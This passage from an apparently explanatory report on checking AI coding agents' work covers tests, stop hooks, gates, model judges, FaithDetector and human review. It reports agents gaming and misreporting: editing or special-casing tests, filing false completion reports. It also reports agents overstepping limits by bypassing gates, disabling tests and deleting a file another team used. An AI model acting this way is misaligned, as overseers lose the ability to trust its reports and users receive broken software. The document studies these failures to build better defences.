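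In-run drift detection depends partly on knowing whether the work is right. A monitor can count repeated commands without access to the right answer, but it has to compare the run with the request to detect a requirement the agent has neglected.

Detecting a fall in quality over time depends entirely on knowing whether the work is right. A success rate is calculated from an acceptance check's verdicts, so a comparison between two periods is only as reliable as that check. A team can compare costs and tool calls without verdicts, but those measures don't show whether the work has got worse.

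Some kinds of retry depend more than others on judging whether the work is right. Resending a request after a server error requires no such judgement, but choosing the best of several finished patches depends entirely on it. Repairing or restarting the work only sometimes requires it, because a crash or a loop can trigger either without it.

Rollback also depends only partly on knowing whether the work is right. A harness can undo a crashed command or back out of an obvious loop without checking the finished work. Undoing a patch that looks complete requires detecting that the patch is wrong and then estimating roughly when the mistake began.

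## Ways to check finished work

When a patch looks complete, only an acceptance check can show that it is wrong, and agents can influence some of these checks much more than others. An agent that writes its own test decides what to test, while a person who tries the product relies much less on the agent's judgement. The table lists the checks roughly from least to most independent of the agent.

| Check | What it reads | Main cost | How wrong work gets through |
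|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own tests | Behaviour the agent chose to test | A few extra steps | The test and the code share a misunderstanding |
| Existing tests | Behaviour that earlier developers specified | Running time | No test covers the faulty case |
| Hidden tests | Behaviour specified out of the agent's sight | Writing them and keeping them separate | The tests are too narrow |
| Completion hook | The result of a fixed command | A delay on every change, including urgent ones | The command checks the wrong thing |
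| Model as judge | Whatever text the harness supplies | Model calls and false alarms | The judge lacks evidence or repeats the agent's mistake |
| Use of the running product | What the program does | A working environment with realistic data | Nobody tries the case that fails |
| Human review | The request, the changes and sometimes the product | Skilled people's time | The reviewer overlooks the fault or trusts the report |

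A completion hook only enforces another check, so it is as independent of the agent as the command it runs.

### Tests the agent writes

The developer in the search example wanted an empty search to "return 0". Suppose the developer meant the program's exit code, but the agent thought this meant the search function's return value. If the agent writes both the code and the test based on that misunderstanding, the test will pass even though the code is wrong.

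Such tests are still worth having because they take little effort and catch slips, where the agent understood the request but its code does something else. A harness can also weed out some useless tests by running each new one on the code from before the fix, since a test that already passes there can't detect the bug. SWE-bench applied a similar filter to its tasks. The filter doesn't help when the agent misread the request, because a test for the wrong behaviour will usually fail on the old code too.

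### Tests that were there before

Existing tests don't reflect the agent's misreading of a request, since people wrote them before the agent saw it. But they mainly check old behaviour, and some check it badly. *SWE-Prometheus* (2026), a benchmark of engineering improvements to real repositories, measures this by deliberately changing the code and checking whether the tests for existing behaviour detect the change. They detected it in 24 of 60 cases and missed it in 27. In the other nine, the tests barely distinguished good code from bad or there were no usable tests.

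A large test suite can miss defects too. One version of *Mingbird* (2026), a harness for small models, passed all 625 of its tests, but an audit then found four defects, including one involving a limit on how much data its web crawler could fetch.

Gaps like these matter most when an agent treats passing tests as proof that the work is finished. In a session that Yang and colleagues examined, an agent had to make sure every table in a database had the same indexes, which speed up searches. Two tests of the indexes passed, and the agent announced "All tasks complete." But its code skipped any table that already had the new type of key, which could leave that table without its indexes.

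A test result can also be wrong because of the machine that produced it. Jarmak cites a study by Ge and Zhang of 1,960 open-source Java projects, whose developers reran 3.2% of their builds without changing the code. Of those, 67.7% gave a different result the second time. The rate for all builds must be lower, since developers rerun the ones they suspect. Jarmak recommends recording a result as "indeterminate" unless there is evidence that the tests ran on the intended version of the code. She also recommends recording every rerun, because repeating an unreliable test until it passes, without recording it, lets more wrong work through, as other retries do.

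### Hidden tests and unmergeable patches

An agent can't tailor its code to a test it never sees. SWE-bench hides its tests from the agent, so its results show how well hidden tests identify acceptable work. METR examined this in *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026).

METR had four maintainers of the Python projects scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest review 296 patches by five models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Most of these patches had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had already merged, and they didn't know whether a person or a model had written each patch. They accepted only 68% of the human patches. METR adjusted for this inconsistency and estimated that the maintainers would still have rejected about half of the AI patches that had passed the tests.

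Some of the rejected half failed to fix the issue or broke other code, but the maintainers rejected others only for their quality, for example because the code was long-winded or ignored the project's conventions. Quality alone accounted for a larger share of the newer models' rejections. The agents got one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human contributor would normally revise the patch after a review. All five models date from 2024 or 2025, so the rejection rate could be quite different today.

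The tests rejected valid fixes less often than they accepted bad ones. Maintainers reviewed failing patches for 27 issues and found that the tests had rejected a valid fix for only one. OpenAI's audit found flaws far more often, but it covered only problems that its model had not solved consistently. On an ordinary task from this benchmark, a failed test is probably stronger evidence that a patch is wrong than a passed test is that it is right.

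### Agents that exploit tests

Sometimes an agent passes a test without trying to meet the requirement behind it. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measured how often this happens by changing the tests in existing benchmarks so that they contradicted the written request. In one task, the correct answer to a counting problem is 2, but the altered test requires 3. Agents had instructions to follow the request and leave the tests alone, so any pass means the agent broke the rules. Some agents edited the test, and others wrote code that recognised the test's input and returned the required value.

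GPT-5 passed 76% of SWE-bench tasks that were impossible to solve honestly because one expected value in the tests had been changed, but only 2.9% of comparable short programming problems. These rates don't carry over to everyday work, where agents have less reason to cheat because an honest solution exists. They do show that a pass can be weak evidence of correct work when the agent can see the tests and can't satisfy them honestly.

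Zhong and colleagues tried several remedies:

- Hiding the tests cut successful cheating to almost nothing, but agents also solved fewer ordinary tasks.
- Making the tests read-only kept the ordinary success rate up and stopped agents from editing them. It did not stop agents from writing code that treated the test's input as a special case.
- A stricter prompt told agents to stop and report a flawed test. On the short problems with self-contradictory tests, it cut GPT-5's cheating from 92% to 1%. On the larger SWE-bench tasks, the fall was only from 66% to 54%.
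- A way to hand the task to a person cut the rate on those larger tasks further, from 54% to 9% for GPT-5. It made much less difference to Claude Opus 4.1.

Letting agents resubmit after a failure raised their average success rate on ordinary tasks from 80% to 83% and their rate of cheating on impossible tasks from 33% to 38%.

The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which measures how often current models cheat, in December 2026. The tracker runs each model through 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats every variant five times (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives rates of 4.1% for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

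The choice of model therefore makes a large difference. But the tracker defines cheating broadly, to include crossing a boundary or reaching a goal in a way that undermines it. In one example, an agent that had to free disk space deleted a file that another team was still using. So the figures aren't rates of test exploitation alone, and a low figure doesn't mean that a model makes few honest mistakes. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) reports the company's argument that even cheating on minor tasks is a warning about more serious ones.

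### Hooks that block completion

A developer can tell an agent to run the tests before it finishes, but then has to trust that it did. With a stop hook, the harness itself runs a script when the agent tries to end its turn, and if the script fails, the turn doesn't end. *Verify*, a short guide to such checks, also recommends that the agent provide evidence, such as the test output or a screenshot, because checking that evidence is quicker than repeating the test.

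The music service Spotify uses a stop hook for agents that change code unsupervised across thousands of software components. Spotify's *Background Coding Agents*, published in December 2025, describes verifiers that format, build and test the code. Each one activates when it detects the type of project. The agent can call the verifiers while it works but isn't told what they do. They return only the most relevant error messages, which saves space in the agent's context. The hook runs every relevant verifier before the agent can open a pull request. If one fails, the agent can't open the pull request and the user gets an error message.

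Mingbird's hook stops the agent from finishing if it has done no work, compares the agent's summary with the files it produced, and checks whether the agent has completed its plan. The hook runs the task's tests only if the working directory contains a test file. *Beyond Code Generation* (2026) describes how GitHub scans agents' changes for security flaws, vulnerable dependencies and exposed passwords before the pull request is final.

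Some hooks replace a judgement with a check that a program can run. In *Bounded Loops* (2026), a privacy policy counts as complete if it contains six required phrases. Anyone can repeat that check and get the same answer, which is an advantage over asking a model. But a policy could contain all six phrases and still misdescribe the company's practices.

### Gates that rely on the agent's own report

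A gate is any check that can stop work from moving forward, and it loses most of its value if its information comes from the agent. Under one rule in Jarmak's *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, an agent's report that it has finished can only make the work ready for verification. The work counts as complete only once something other than the agent has observed the evidence. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* catalogues 193 reliability practices and 13 research leads, drawing on 164 scholarly works and 100 practitioner accounts, among other sources. Jarmak warns that the strength of the evidence varies by topic.

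Real gates often fall short of this. *The System Around the Model*, an article about the catalogue, cites a post by Jarmak about a release gate with ten inputs, four of which were reports from the component the gate was supposed to check. A better model wouldn't fix that gate, because the gate would still rely partly on the component's reports about itself.

The mechanism that records test results can have a similar weakness. *IACDM* (2026) tested a development method in which a hook recorded whether the tests had passed. The hook failed to record anything in 4 of 12 projects. Each time, the agent got past the block by giving the hook real output from a test run, and openly reported the workaround. The hook would also have accepted invented results. The written completion records for those four projects included the correct test result but omitted the hook's failure.

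Jarmak's review system closes one such gap by reading its rules from the main version of the code, which the proposed change can't alter. If the rules are missing there, the check fails instead of approving everything.

A gate can also have bugs. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) tested gates on customer-service tasks and found no statistically significant benefit. If anything, results were slightly worse with them. In the runs the study examined closely, the verifier assembled its evidence summary badly when tools returned long outputs. A team should test a gate on known good and bad work before relying on it.

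### A gate that checked the paperwork

Meiklejohn describes a more time-consuming failure in *Opt-In Isn't a Guardrail* (2026). He spent three weeks on a gate for the agents that build his live-music app. Each pull request needed a permit file stating the scope and risk of the change and pointing to proof that the tests had passed. Agents skipped, broke or bypassed the gate nine times, and he responded each time with another rule or script. At one point, every attempt to upload code regenerated the proof file, which counted as an unsaved change and blocked the upload.

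Eventually the gate worked as he had designed it. In April 2026, an agent added an animation of a bursting heart to the app's live chat. The change had a valid permit and passed the tests, but it crashed nearly every page as soon as the page finished loading. The tests had checked the page only while it was loading, when it showed the expected spinner.

The app went blank during a concert that its users were following. Meiklejohn couldn't revert the change in the normal way, because the pull request for the revert would also have had to pass the gate and the tests, and he didn't have ten minutes to wait. He bypassed the gate and rolled back three releases directly at his hosting provider.

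His gate required proof but didn't check what the proof showed. It also treated a rollback to a working version like any new change, although that version had already run in production. A gate needs a faster route for emergency rollbacks, with a record of who used it.

### A second model as judge

A model can assess things that a test can't, such as whether a change does more than the user asked. *Harness Engineering*, a guide to such controls, says that ordinary automated checks take milliseconds to seconds, while model-based checks are slower and more expensive, and can give different answers to the same question.

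Spotify added a judge because some agents refactored code or disabled unreliable tests without being asked. After the verifiers run, the judge reads the original prompt and the changed lines. It rejects about a quarter of sessions, and the agent corrects its work in about half of those. The most common reason for rejection is that the agent went beyond its instructions. A reader can often see this from the prompt and the changes alone, but it is much harder to tell from them whether the program works. At the time of writing, Spotify had not evaluated the judge, so these figures don't show how many rejections were justified or how many bad changes the judge missed.

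A small random sample may contain too few defects to measure the detection rate reliably. If 20 of every 1,000 changes are defective, a random sample of 100 contains about two defects, and missing one of them lowers the measured rate by 50 percentage points. Jarmak recommends sampling many more defective and borderline cases than would occur naturally, then weighting the results to match how often those cases occur in real work.

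Model judges can also look for cheating. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) found that, on short programming problems, a model judge detected clear cases very well and tests held back from the agent added little. In Zhong and colleagues' experiments, model judges caught 86% to 89% of the cheating on short problems but only 42% to 65% on SWE-bench tasks, where patches are larger and the excuses for cheating are more plausible.

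### Checking the report against the record

FaithDetector, which Yang and colleagues presented in November 2026, is a judge that asks only whether an agent's report is true to its trajectory. It uses the model GPT-6 Astra and works in three steps:

1. It splits the report into claims that the record could confirm or contradict, such as "all tests pass" or "the list has infinite scroll".
2. It looks for the matching evidence in the trajectory. It checks whether the agent described its observations correctly, credited each result to the right version of the code, did everything it listed as complete, and had grounds for its explanations.
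3. It labels each claim faithful or unfaithful and quotes the evidence for that label.

In the infinite-scroll case, the code loaded more items only when the user pressed a button, so FaithDetector flagged the claim.

Yang and colleagues compared it with a baseline in which the same model received the same material and a one-sentence request to find unfaithful claims. The test covered 2,356 claims from 409 reports, which two of the researchers had labeled or checked.

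| | FaithDetector | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Macro-F1 | 93.06% | 80.42% |
| Share of unfaithful claims found (recall) | 86.98% | 59.71% |
| Share of alarms that were right (precision) | 90.93% | 78.75% |

Macro-F1 is the average of two F1 scores, one for faithful claims and one for unfaithful ones. The percentages imply that FaithDetector found about 421 of 484 unfaithful claims and wrongly flagged about 42 accurate ones, while the baseline found about 289 and wrongly flagged about 78. This shows that a model does much better when given a specific list of what to compare than when asked generally to look for problems.

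The scores could be somewhat too high, because the researchers excluded claims that the record couldn't settle, and their labels may share some of the detector's mistakes. FaithDetector can also be too strict. In one case, it flagged an agent's claim that an installation command had created a file, because the agent never confirmed that the file existed. The command normally creates that file. The reports all came from public projects, so FaithDetector's accuracy on a company's private code is unknown.

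Even a perfect version of FaithDetector couldn't show that the software works. If the agent in the search example hides lost database connections and reports only that all 16 tests passed, its report is true. FaithDetector could correctly flag the report only if the agent also claimed that other searches behaved as before.

### When a judge adds little

A second check helps only to the extent that it catches mistakes the first one misses. In the earlier example, the agent gets 40% of its tasks right and the tests accept all correct work and 20% of wrong work, so about 23% of accepted work is wrong. Adding a judge with the same acceptance rates lowers that share to about 6% if its mistakes are unrelated to those of the tests, but leaves it at 23% if the judge accepts the same wrong patches.

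A judge tends towards the second case when it sees only what the agent saw. Suppose the agent misreads "return 0", and the judge receives the request, the patch and the agent's explanation. The judge may well accept the explanation, since nothing it received points to the other reading. The same thing happens when an agent reads an outdated file and passes it on to the judge. More judges don't necessarily help, because copies of one model tend to share its errors, as repeated attempts do. Jarmak uses judges from different model families for this reason, but notes that they can still make the same mistakes.

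Voting can even discard a correct answer. In a study by Bertalanič that Jarmak cites, majority voting scored up to 32.3 percentage points lower than picking a correct answer whenever the candidates included one. Giving one judge new evidence may be a better use of the money.

### Using the running product

Running the program exposes faults that are hard to see in a patch. In one of Yang and colleagues' cases, an agent raised the limit on search results from 100 to 20,000 and told the user to search again to see everything. The search page still requested only 100 results, so a new search would have shown no change. In another case, an agent had to replace text boxes with a dropdown menu. The agent changed one form and, after the build passed, reported that all the changes were in place. Opening the page would have shown that its other controls for adding and editing entries still used text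 boxes.

A harness can automate such a visit with a program that controls a browser. After the outage, Meiklejohn added a check to his browser tests that fails if a page produces an uncaught error. This would have caught the crash, provided the test waited for the page to finish loading. The agent can also use the browser itself, but somebody still has to check its account of what it saw.

Most of the effort goes into setting up the environment, which needs a database, user accounts and realistic data. Some products also need particular hardware. Spotify's verifiers, for instance, ran only on one type of Linux machine, while its iPhone apps need Apple computers. Faulty work gets through when nobody tries the case that fails. For example, a few clicks through the search program would probably not include a search during a database outage.

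Some faults appear only after weeks of ordinary use. Jarmak has built a check that compares her evaluation tool's scores with whether accepted changes survive for 30 days. If the two stop agreeing, the check blocks publication of the tool's headline results. The check has never run on live data, so there is no evidence yet that it works.

### Human review

A person can notice that the request itself was mistaken, which no check derived from that request can do. But people are expensive and inconsistent. The maintainers in METR's study rejected about a third of the human patches that their own projects had once merged, though they had no automated tests to consult and some of the issues were old. On average they still rated those patches about 90% of the way to acceptable, so many of the rejections were probably matters of taste.

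Reviewers also miss faults. Meiklejohn approved a series of fixes to his gate that could not work, because he mistook a sentence in an instruction file for an enforced rule. Spotify warns that wrong changes that pass every test are hard to spot when an agent is updating thousands of components. Review can also fail when the reviewer is right, if the system records a rejection but lets the change go ahead. Jarmak recommends testing for this by deliberately rejecting a change and checking whether the system blocks it.

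Reviewers can't read everything, so Yang and colleagues suggest concentrating on the claims that decide what gets merged or deployed. One agent, for example, reported that its fix was "already on that PR", but the pull request had merged more than an hour before the fix existed. A reviewer could have caught this by comparing the time of the merge with the time of the fix, without reading any code.

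Jarmak adds that reviewers should regularly look at some work that no automated check has flagged. If they see only flagged work, they never find the mistakes that every check missed.
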